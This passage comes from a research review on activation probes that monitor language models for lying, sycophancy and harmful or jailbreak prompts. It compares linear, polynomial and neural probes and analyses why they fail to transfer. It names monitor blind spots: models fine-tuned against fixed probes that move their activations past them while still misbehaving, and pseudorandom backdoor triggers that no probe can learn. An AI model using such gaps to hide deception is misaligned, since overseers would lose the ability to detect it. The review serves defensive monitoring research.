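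It is also unclear what the factual probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the answer still contained the correct fact. At 4B and 27B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 both on those examples and on successful lies. Kumar acknowledges that the probe may detect the instruction to deceive. In that case, some failed transfers may reflect differences between prompts, and the three datasets would reveal less about lying itself than they appear to.

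### One boundary across many styles

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot. The probe trained on plain answers averaged an AUROC of 0.759 across the styles on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. Kumar initially attributed the drop to larger models following style instructions more faithfully and so overwriting the cues the probe had learned.

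A follow-up experiment complicates this. Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. For the 27B model, this experiment used layer 34, while the first had used layer 27. Without the extra styles, the probe averaged 0.485 on the four test styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Adding the extra styles raised the layer 34 average to 0.983.

Most of the apparent recovery from 0.485 to 0.983 therefore came with the change of layer, and only the last 0.062 from more varied training data. The scores without augmentation also differ between the two experiments at 4B, where robotic answers went from 0.542 to 0.993, and the paper does not explain why. The follow-up does show that a single hyperplane can separate honest from deceptive answers across all eight styles at both 4B and 27B, so even if the styles form separate modes, a linear probe can handle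 them.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four settings from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models told in their own words. In one setting, the model answers an open-ended question about whether it knows how to do something hazardous, and it counts as lying if it denies knowledge it has. In this setting, the logistic-regression probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had an AUROC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another.

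An AUROC of 0.14 means that a random lie scored higher than a random honest answer only 14% of the time. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights gives an AUROC of 0.86, so the probe's direction carries information about lying in this setting, but honest answers tend to get the higher scores, which are meant to indicate lies. At the ordinary threshold the probe caught at most 1% of the lies, and lowering the threshold would have flagged honest answers first.

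Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that the probe responds to denial, refusal or dangerous subject matter. All the lies in this setting are denials, and the honest answers they are compared with are mostly admissions, so such a probe could get nearly every comparison backwards without detecting deception at all. Natarajan and colleagues' score of 0.374 on MASK may also reflect something other than deception. In one of their examples, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model tells the truth about a software problem, and the general probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe reacts to a reply that doesn't fit the role.

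Kumar concludes from the transfer results that kinds of deception become more disjoint as models grow, and the mean of the six transfers is lowest at 27B. Two of those six, 0.147 and 0.222, lower the mean even though they are among the strongest signals in the table, because their sign is reversed. If each probe could use whichever sign works better, the means from the smallest model to the largest would be 0.63, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67, with no clear trend.

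A probe can rank examples in reverse on a new dataset even when a shared direction separates both datasets. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements can rank false negated statements above true ones, while the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues described still works. Kinds of lie could be arranged in the same way. Suppose one kind shifts activations by g + r and another by g − r, where g and r are perpendicular, the noise is equal in all directions, and each kind is 6 standard deviations from honest text. If a mass-mean probe trained on the first kind has an AUROC of 0.14 on the second, the shift along g is about 3.7 standard deviations, and a probe along g alone would have an AUROC of 0.995 on both kinds.

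If g is zero, the two kinds of lie are exact opposites. The four groups then form an XOR if the honest baselines also differ along some other axis. Below-chance transfer is therefore a reason to suspect an XOR, but it cannot prove there is one.

Quadratic probes can separate the classes in an XOR pattern because their boundaries are curved, but they did not consistently beat logistic regression on these datasets. On Mistral, their average AUROC over the four settings and two layers was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. On Gemma-2-27B they did better, with 0.54 compared with 0.49, mostly because of the hazardous-knowledge setting. These results don't show whether the lies and honest answers in Liars' Bench are linearly separable, because none of the probes were trained on them.

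### One probe trained on every type

The weaker claim needs a different experiment. A researcher would collect examples of every kind of deception, train one linear probe on all of them, and train a separate linear probe for each kind, then compare them on new examples. A small neural network trained on the same mixture would show whether a curved boundary helps. If the joint linear probe matched the separate ones, a single hyperplane would be enough for those kinds of deception. If the joint probe did much worse than the separate ones but the neural network did not, the likely cause would be the geometry of the activations.

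The comparison should also use one threshold for all kinds of deception. An AUROC computed within each kind doesn't reflect differences in probe scores between kinds. A probe can score lies above honest answers within both role-play and sandbagging, but also score honest role-play answers above every sandbagged answer. No single threshold would then work for both.

The closest experiment is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of true and false claims: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They then added three published tests of deception, covering insider trading, sandbagging and role-play, and built two new datasets intended to be hard.

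One of the new datasets covers sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. For the honest counterpart, they used the same question and expert, but had the expert favour the model's original answer.

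In the other new dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false claims, so the researchers label true statements as lies. These "expectation-inverted" labels reverse the usual ones, so a probe that tracks factual truth should classify the statements backwards. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary claims.

Probes trained on a single dataset had AUROCs above 0.95 on new examples from that dataset. Those trained on ordinary claims transferred well to each other's datasets, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. When Ying and colleagues trained one logistic regression on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

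The joint probe succeeded even though it had to flag false statements in ordinary conversations and true statements under the dishonest persona. A linear probe could not do this if the model represented only truth and persona, as separate directions added together, because the label would be an XOR of the two. The model's activations must therefore contain something else that a linear probe can use, perhaps a direct representation of whether a statement violates the user's expectations. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern.

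For these datasets, the evidence favours a single hyperplane. The researchers' second measurement is more useful for judging a monitor. The joint direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider-trading examples, so some kinds of lie remain harder to detect than others. The researchers do not report recall at a low false positive rate, and the joint probe was trained on every kind of lie in the datasets. They advise training on data that are as varied as possible and assuming that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

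Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and another on a mixture of the three. The probe trained on the mixture was not the best in any of the four Liars' Bench settings. This seems to be the opposite result, but those settings contain other kinds of lie in other contexts, so it shows how well the probes transfer to unfamiliar data, not whether one direction can cover the three kinds in the mixture.

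The same disagreement exists in research on whether models represent the correctness of their answers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly to others and concluded that different tasks use perpendicular subspaces. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, training probes on many tasks at once and testing them on tasks left out of training. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of that study, probes lost about 25% accuracy on unfamiliar data when trained on one dataset, but transferred reliably when trained on more than 40. Both results can be true, because two task-specific directions can be perpendicular while a third direction works for both tasks.

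Training data may matter more than the shape of the probe in comparisons between published detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ most in the make-up of their training data. The largest training set had 129,776 responses. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has a larger collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood, although most are artificial and 19 of the families reuse existing datasets with follow-up questions added. Such a collection would be large enough to compare one joint linear probe with 28 separate ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) instead restricts a probe to the components of the activations that might transfer.

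A joint probe can work on every dataset even if the model has no single representation of deception, because a logistic regression with thousands of dimensions available can add up a separate cue for each dataset. Ying and colleagues looked for separate cues by training a joint probe, removing its direction from the activations and training again. The first five directions they found this way all worked well across the datasets. After removing these and others shared by smaller groups of datasets, they could still find directions that detected falsehood in one dataset and were near chance on the rest. They conclude that general and dataset-specific directions coexist.

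They also tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, and steering along the general one slightly reduced it. One explanation they offer is that the probe built the general direction merely by adding specific ones together, though its origin matters less for detection. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual knowledge, although the general direction also reflected sycophancy.

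The arrangement of the modes can also change as a model is trained further. Probes trained on ordinary claims detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The alignment of the probes' directions changed in a similar way in Qwen models, but only when the researchers used stronger regularisation. Further training may move one kind of lie away from the others, so a developer who finds that a single hyperplane works for one version of a model needs to check again after the next round of training.

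## Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Requests for a bomb recipe, a fake job advert and a racist joke have little in common except that a model should refuse all three. If a model represents only their topics, harmful requests will form many modes in its activations. If it also represents their harmfulness, the activations will share a component that a probe can detect with a single direction.

### How closely the kinds of harm align

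In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used ten harmful prompts per kind and, as harmless examples, ten prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions for chatbots. The probes read the outputs of the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which worked slightly better than the residual stream. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples.

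To see how many dimensions the 55 directions span, the researchers stacked the weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, whose squares show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long, a typical one therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the dominant axis. If the modes themselves were aligned this closely, using one direction for all of them would reduce the separation by less than 3%.

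The effective rank can hide exceptions, though. Even if two of the 55 directions were perpendicular to all the others, the dominant axis would still account for 96% of the total.

The choice of harmless prompts also makes the directions more similar. Suppose the Alpaca prompts and each kind of harmful prompt are simply different topics, all equally far apart. The centres of Alpaca and any two kinds of harm then form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from Alpaca to the two harms meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their shared direction would detect "not Alpaca" rather than harm. Shah and colleagues found much closer alignment, so their harmful prompts do resemble each other, but those prompts all come from one dataset and may share a style.

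When the researchers steered the model away from the dominant direction, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful requests rose from 89% to 100% at the best setting. The probes worked less well as a detector. The researchers flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes flagged it, and tested this rule on mathematics problems and on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Accuracy averaged 65%, and the rule missed many HarmBench requests at early and late layers. It missed even more on Qwen2-7B. Because the 55 directions are nearly the same, the highest of their scores is not much more informative than a single score, so the test does not show how well 55 substantially different probes would work.

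Maruyama and Pace found less alignment in an exploratory report that has not been peer-reviewed. They studied 39 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo 3 7B from the start of training to the finished chat model. They computed a mass-mean direction for each of seven categories of harm, using up to 1,000 training prompts per category and Alpaca prompts as the harmless class.

The directions for the seven categories of harm shared a component but never merged into one. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight cluster. Privacy violations stayed furthest from it, with hate speech and discrimination in between. When the developers began training the model as an assistant, privacy and hate speech moved closer to the general direction. A rough version of this arrangement was already present in the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything,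 so some of the apparent modes of harm may be clusters of vocabulary.

### A single direction on ordinary prompts

A shared component is useful for detection if it is large compared with the noise. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested this on 12 small models from four families. Each direction came from 100 Alpaca instructions and 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of direct harmful instructions. The test added harmful prompts from two other collections and 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

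The last column of the table gives the recall expected from the AUROC if the harmful prompts formed a single cluster and the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Expected for one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean direction, 12 models | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Direction fitted to maximise AUROC, 12 models | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
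| Same method, last token of a chat-formatted prompt, 4 models | 0.993 | 0.908 | 0.87 |
| ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.44 |

An AUROC of 0.982 with a recall of 0.797 does not show that the probe missed a mode, because a single cluster would produce a slightly larger gap between the two figures. The figures do not rule out several modes either, because four perpendicular modes can produce similar figures, and missing a rare mode barely lowers the AUROC. Recall for each kind of harm, measured at one shared threshold, would be much more informative.

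ShieldGemma's recall was well below the figure for one cluster, and it was lowest when the harmless prompts came from XSTest. A few alarming but harmless prompts can therefore lower recall by raising the threshold. In Llorente-Saguer's test, 1% of the harmless prompts is only seven or eight.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the mass-mean direction from the activations and fitted a new one. The new direction's AUROC averaged only 0.598 on the four chat models, which Llorente-Saguer takes as evidence that the signal is concentrated along one direction. When Shah and colleagues did something similar, the new probes remained accurate. Neither procedure counts modes, and the two results are compatible because the researchers removed different directions. Removing the mass-mean direction makes the two class means equal in the fitting data, so no hyperplane can separate the classes perfectly there.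 Shah and colleagues removed the direction of a trained probe, which usually leaves part of the difference in means for the next probe to find.

Llorente-Saguer used clean, single-turn English prompts and did not test jailbreaks. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, covered a wider range, with seven safety benchmarks and nine models of up to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on a mixture of all seven benchmarks had an average AUROC of 0.941 on new prompts at the best layer, and caught 56% of the unsafe ones at a 3% false positive rate.

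Other detectors in the same study summarise scores from every layer. The AUROC was 0.950 with linear scores and 0.942 with scores based on each prompt's nearest neighbours, which can follow a curved boundary. If no hyperplane could separate harmful requests from other requests, the nearest-neighbour version should have done better. But nearest-neighbour methods can do badly in thousands of dimensions for other reasons, so this is only moderate evidence that a flat boundary is enough.

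Sim and Park then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The single-layer probe's average AUROC fell to 0.842, with 0.975 on XSTest but only 0.751 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations. On the three benchmarks they had marked as hard in advance, the nearest-neighbour detector did worst, at 0.789, compared with 0.825 for the linear detector and 0.837 for one that compares the distances to the two class averages. Using a more flexible detector did not solve the main problem, which was that the training data did not resemble the test data.

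### Jailbreak methods absent from training

Jailbreaks change the form of a request as well as its subject. One method dictates the opening words of the model's answer, and another replaces letters with digits. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts, probably counting the unmodified requests. They recorded whether each of five models complied and trained probes to predict this from activations at the prompt's last token.

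The label marks whether the jailbreak succeeded, not whether the request was harmful. Every prompt in the dataset is a harmful request, so a good detector of harmful requests would flag them all and fail to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

On new prompts from familiar methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. The table gives the mean accuracy in these tests.

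| Probe | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Small transformer | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Across the five models, the linear probes averaged 0.59, the neural networks 0.57 and the transformers 0.61. These averages appear to include one test on familiar methods, so the true figures for unfamiliar methods may be slightly lower.

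Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different, non-linear features of the prompts. The transfer results are better evidence that the features differ than that they are non-linear. If the linear probes had failed because their decision boundary was flat, the two non-linear types of probe should have done clearly better on the same activations. All three types failed, as one would expect if the training data didn't cover a region of the activation space.

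Accuracy may also exaggerate the differences between methods. Each held-out test used all 300 of a method's prompts, so successes and failures were probably unequal in number. On Gemma, the most successful method worked only 35% of the time. A probe could rank that method's prompts perfectly and still be only 35% accurate if their unusual format pushed every score above the threshold for predicting success. On Ministral, where the best method worked more than 90% of the time, the same mistake could produce high accuracy. Reporting AUROC for each method would help distinguish poor ranking from a misplaced threshold.

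### Probes that read words and format

The probes in all these experiments may be responding to the words and format of harmful prompts rather than to harm in any form. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca instructions did. Final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any direction, but less visible differences are harder to remove.

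Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that surface cues in a prompt's wording explain most of the performance of probes for harmful requests. They trained linear support vector machines and similar classifiers on the last layer's activations and found accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases often did nearly as well, with most results above 95%. The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. For Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on Alpaca and a set called ForbiddenQuestions detected 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would fail in this way, since AdvBench consists of instructions.

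To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the edited prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these prompts in a different form, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also classified as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words.

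A small neural network made the same mistakes on the edited prompts, so a linear boundary was not the cause. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But the question may have led them to compute something they would not compute otherwise, so this doesn't prove that the answer was available in the activations the probes used.

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports an even sharper drop in the AUROC of linear probes, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after highly predictive words were removed. An AUROC that far below chance means the remaining text contained a strong cue that pointed to the wrong label. Deleting words can also change what a prompt asks for, which makes its label less certain.

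Maruyama and Pace's checkpoints offer a cleaner control, because a network at the start of training has no concept of harm. Directions from the earliest checkpoints still had AUROCs of about 0.9. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the finished chat model's scores remained high. So a probe can score very well from vocabulary alone, but later in training the activations also contain a signal that remains when the wording changes.

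Evidence on whether probes detect more than surface wording is mixed. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes scoring a prompt token by token become too sensitive to biological terms and flag harmless professional questions. But it also reports that probes trained on the original models reach AUROCs of up to 0.989 on models fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers, where a probe that only recognised the surface form of words should fail.

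*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measures how much better probes detect unsafe prompts than classifiers that see only the text. It uses XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?", that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on four models and tested them only on types of prompt left out of training. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

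On OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes had not seen, their advantage over the text classifier shrank. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, and the classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so a few of these apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

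A threshold that Tsatsos chose to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Overfitting may explain part of this drop. The new threshold caught fewer toxic prompts than the default did, so it must be stricter, but a probe with an AUROC near 0.9 would normally need a looser threshold to catch 90% of new examples. This suggests that Tsatsos set the threshold on the same 450 prompts used to train the probe, which would get more extreme scores than new prompts. A developer should set the threshold on prompts that the probe has not seen and that resemble its intended use.

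Probe performance fell less when the model changed than when the dataset changed. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to later models trained from the same base, and the AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. Llorente-Saguer found one exception, Gemma-3. At a 1% false positive rate, a direction from the base model detected 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat version, compared with 75.1% for the chat version's own direction.

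### Telling a keyword detector from a missed mode

Suppose harmfulness shifts activations by 2 standard deviations of the noise along one axis, and alarming vocabulary shifts them by 4 along a perpendicular axis. If every harmful prompt in the training set uses alarming words and no harmless prompt does, a mass-mean probe points along the sum of the two shifts. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts without alarming words, the probe catches 98% of harmful requests in alarming language but only 8% of those in calm language. If a fifth of the harmful requests in a test are calmly worded, overall recall is still 80%.

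A probe that ignores vocabulary might also catch 98% of the familiar kinds of harm but be unable to distinguish an unfamiliar kind from harmless requests. If that kind makes up a fifth of the harmful requests, overall recall is 79%. Both test results come from a probe that works well on most requests and fails on one group.

The two probes make different errors when wording and kind of harm vary independently:

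| Test prompts | Keyword detector | Probe that misses a kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm, calm wording | mostly missed | caught |
| Unfamiliar harm, alarming wording | caught | missed |
| Harmless, alarming wording | mostly flagged | passed |

In the example, the keyword detector flags 89% of harmless prompts written in alarming language. When tested on these prompts and calmly worded harmful requests, the detector has an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranks the two groups almost entirely backwards. *The Illusion of Intent* may have found the same kind of reversal, since missing a kind of harm would not by itself make a probe rank the groups backwards.

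Existing tests rarely vary the type of request separately from its surface features, because a new kind of harm usually brings its own vocabulary, and a new jailbreak method brings its own format. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In a small pilot study, training probes on such pairs made them more robust to this test. Researchers can also compare the probe with a classifier given only the text, reporting results for each kind of harm. If both miss the same kinds, vocabulary is the likelier cause of the probe's errors.

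Privacy, the outlier in OLMo, would be a good test case. A user can ask a model to help "stalk" a former partner or to help find out where that person lives now. If a probe trained on the other categories flags the first request but misses the second, it probably relies too much on wording. If it misses both and also doesn't flag harmless questions about stalking, privacy is more likely to be a mode that the probe's direction doesn't cover.

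## Probes that can draw more than one boundary

If a probe's direction does not cover privacy violations, a developer can train a second linear probe on them and raise an alarm when either probe fires. With K probes, the combined rule flags an activation x when

max(w₁·x + b₁, …, w_K·x + b_K) > 0.

Each linear probe flags a half-space, so a rule that flags an activation when any probe does will flag a union of half-spaces. The region it leaves unflagged is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. The rule therefore suits cases where several harmful modes lie around one convex region of harmless activations.

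A rule can flag an example whenever at least one of several linear probes does. With enough probes, this rule can separate two finite sets of examples if and only if no positive example lies in the convex hull of the negatives. If a positive lies outside the hull, some hyperplane separates it from every negative, so the rule needs at most one probe per positive. If a positive lies inside the hull, every probe that flags it also flags some negative, so adding probes does not help.

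Two probes are enough for the XOR layout. One flags x₁ + x₂ > 1 and the other flags x₁ + x₂ < −1, so each catches one positive mode and neither flags the negatives. But taking the maximum over probes cannot isolate the bluffs in the slab layout, however many probes are used, because the bluffs lie between the confident answers and the admissions of ignorance. Isolating them requires a minimum instead, which flags only the intersection, where every probe fires. The minimum fails when harmless activations lie between harmful modes.

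Separate probes also help when a single hyperplane could divide the centres of the modes from the centre of the negatives. With sixteen perpendicular modes 6σ from the negatives, one shared direction had a recall of 20% at 1% false positives, while sixteen separate probes had 99.7%. Those figures assume that the developer knows the directions exactly. If each probe is instead a mass-mean probe in 4,096 dimensions, trained on 20 examples of its mode and plenty of negatives, noise in the averages tilts the probes so far that recall drops to about 19%. With 200 examples per mode, recall is about 94%. A single mass-mean probe trained on all the same positives would have a recall of 4% with 20 examples per mode and 13% with 200. Getting most of the benefit of separate probes therefore takes thousands of positives sorted by mode.

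More probes also mean more false alarms. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues suggest running 50 or more probes for different concepts on every conversation. If 50 independent probes each flagged 1% of harmless conversations, about 39% of those conversations would set off at least one. Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag no more than about 0.02% of harmless conversations.

Training can sort the positives by mode when nobody has labelled them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a set of 16 probes at one layer. All 16 are trained to classify every token from a harmless answer as harmless, while each token from a harmful answer is assigned to one probe, which is trained to detect it. The study used the scores to fine-tune models rather than to monitor them, so it gives no detection rates. A single linear probe and 16 non-linear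 ones led to similar trade-offs between safety and usefulness. When the probes stayed fixed during fine-tuning, the models learned to move their activations across the probes' boundaries while still behaving badly, and the 16 non-linear probes did not prevent this any better than the single linear probe.

### Mixtures of hyperplanes and distances to centroids

Prasanth and Sharma's classifier gives several hyperplanes to the negative class as well as to the positive one. The score of class c is

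s_c(x) = (1/α) · log Σₘ exp(α(w_{c,m}·x + b_{c,m})),

which is a smooth version of the maximum. With M hyperplanes, it exceeds the true maximum by at most log(M)/α. The classifier flags x if the positive class has the higher score.

If a probe gives each class one or more linear scores and picks the class with the highest score, the region it flags no longer has to be a union of half-spaces. In the slab layout, z is the position along the confidence axis, with the bluffs near zero. If the positive class has a constant score of 1 and the negative class has the two scores z and −z, the probe flags x exactly when |z| < 1. With enough hyperplanes, this kind of probe can reproduce any boundary made of flat pieces.

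Training is harder than for logistic regression, because the loss is no longer convex and bad starting values can leave some hyperplanes unused. Prasanth and Sharma start from clusters in the data, raise α gradually and penalise hyperplanes that rarely have the highest score. Their method was 96.8% accurate on two interlocking spirals, compared with 55.8% for logistic regression, and 99.4% accurate on concentric circles. For such shapes, however, it first passed the points through random sine and cosine functions, so the experiment does not show how much the hyperplanes contributed. On three small standard datasets that did not need this step, it scored 0 to 2.3 percentage points higher than logistic regression. None of the tests used activations from a language model.

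A distance-to-centroid probe stores one average activation, or centroid, per mode and gives x the label of the nearest one. It is a special case of the same design. Since

−|x − c|² = 2c·x − |c|² − |x|²,

and |x|² is the same for every centroid, comparing distances amounts to comparing the linear scores 2c·x − |c|². The weights come directly from the averages, so there is nothing to optimise, but there is also no correction for unrelated features.

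A different rule flags x if it lies within a fixed distance of a harmful centroid. This draws a ball around each harmful mode, so it can catch positives surrounded by negatives. It works badly in high dimensions because it keeps the |x|² term, which cancels when two squared distances are compared. Suppose a harmful mode and a harmless one are 6σ apart in 4,096 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction. The distance to the harmful centroid alone has an AUROC of about 0.61, while comparing the distances to both centroids has an AUROC above 0.999 on the same activations.

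### Polynomial probes

A quadratic probe adds squares and products of coordinates to the linear score. The product x₁·x₂ separates the classes in the XOR layout, and so does the squared projection (x₁ + x₂)², which is 4 for both positive modes and 0 for both negative ones. If the positive class lies in a slab centred on zero, a negative weight on the squared projection (q·x)² separates it from the negatives on either side. Layouts with more alternations between classes need higher powers. On a ring of alternating clusters like the one in Gorriz's simulation, a polynomial of degree n can separate 2n clusters, so four clusters need degree 2 and ten need degree 5.

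The number of weights grows quickly with the degree. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, limited it by building each higher-order term from powers of a few projections:

s(x) = b + w·x + Σᵣ λ₂ᵣ(u₂ᵣ·x)² + Σᵣ λ₃ᵣ(u₃ᵣ·x)³ + …

The polynomial probe used 64 projections for each power from the second to the fifth. For Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 numbers, this takes 1.38 million weights, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe. An unrestricted quadratic term alone would need 14.5 million.

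They trained the polynomial's terms one at a time. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression and froze it, trained the squared terms to correct its errors, froze those, and continued up to the fifth powers. A developer can stop after any term and still have a working classifier. At test time, the probe computes the linear part and adds the next term only if the estimated probability of harm lies between τ and 1 − τ, where τ is a threshold below one half. Most prompts are easy and need only the linear part. On Gemma, this performed roughly as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more computation on average than a linear probe.

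Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labelled texts with many adversarial prompts. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
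| Bilinear (quadratic) | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Small neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe scored 0.9 points higher than the linear probe on average. Both scored about 11 points lower on the test set than on a held-out part of the training data, so the mismatch between those two sources of prompts lowered scores by more than ten times as much as the curved boundary raised them.

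The polynomial's gains were larger than average on some kinds of harm. On Gemma, it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. Maruyama and Pace found that the directions for privacy and hate speech were the least aligned with the rest in another model, so a single direction may cover these modes badly. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also rise because a probe flags that kind of prompt more or less often, so AUROCs for each category would be better evidence.

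The extra flexibility did not hurt transfer in the one model and layer that Oldfield and colleagues tested. On ToxicChat, the polynomial probe flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and had higher recall (82% against 79%). But the researchers used 87,000 training texts, so overfitting was less of a danger than it would be for most developers. They did not try small training sets, which they expect would need stronger regularisation. On the lies in Liars' Bench, where the probes had only 1,000 training examples, quadratic probes did not consistently beat linear ones.

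### Small neural networks

A neural probe with one hidden layer has the score

s(x) = a·ReLU(Wx + c) + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W draws its own hyperplane, and the last step combines them. Two hidden units are enough for an XOR or a slab, and with enough units the probe can approximate any continuous boundary. Geometry therefore sets almost no limit on what it can represent, and the question becomes what it learns from the data available.

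A neural probe often learns no more than a linear one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that neural probes for harmful content had lower AUROCs than linear probes on the model they were trained on. They also did worse at low false-positive rates when moved to other models. Nor do neural probes keep their thresholds much better when the monitored model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), thresholds set before an update failed the study's test in seven of nine cases for the neural probe and eight of nine for the linear one. The neural probe's AUROC had changed by less than 0.01, and resetting its threshold fixed all nine cases.

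*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that more expressive probes cannot solve the detection problem in general. Suppose a model misbehaves on a trigger computed by something close to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random. A neural probe could represent this trigger but could not learn it from a feasible number of examples, because predicting it better than chance on new inputs would mean telling the function's outputs from random. The behaviour has a huge number of modes, and their locations follow no learnable pattern. This is a worst case, and the paper acknowledges that non-linear probes may succeed on simpler triggers. The argument shows that no probe design is guaranteed to work, but it does not show that ordinary deception is this hard to learn.

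### Sparse-autoencoder features

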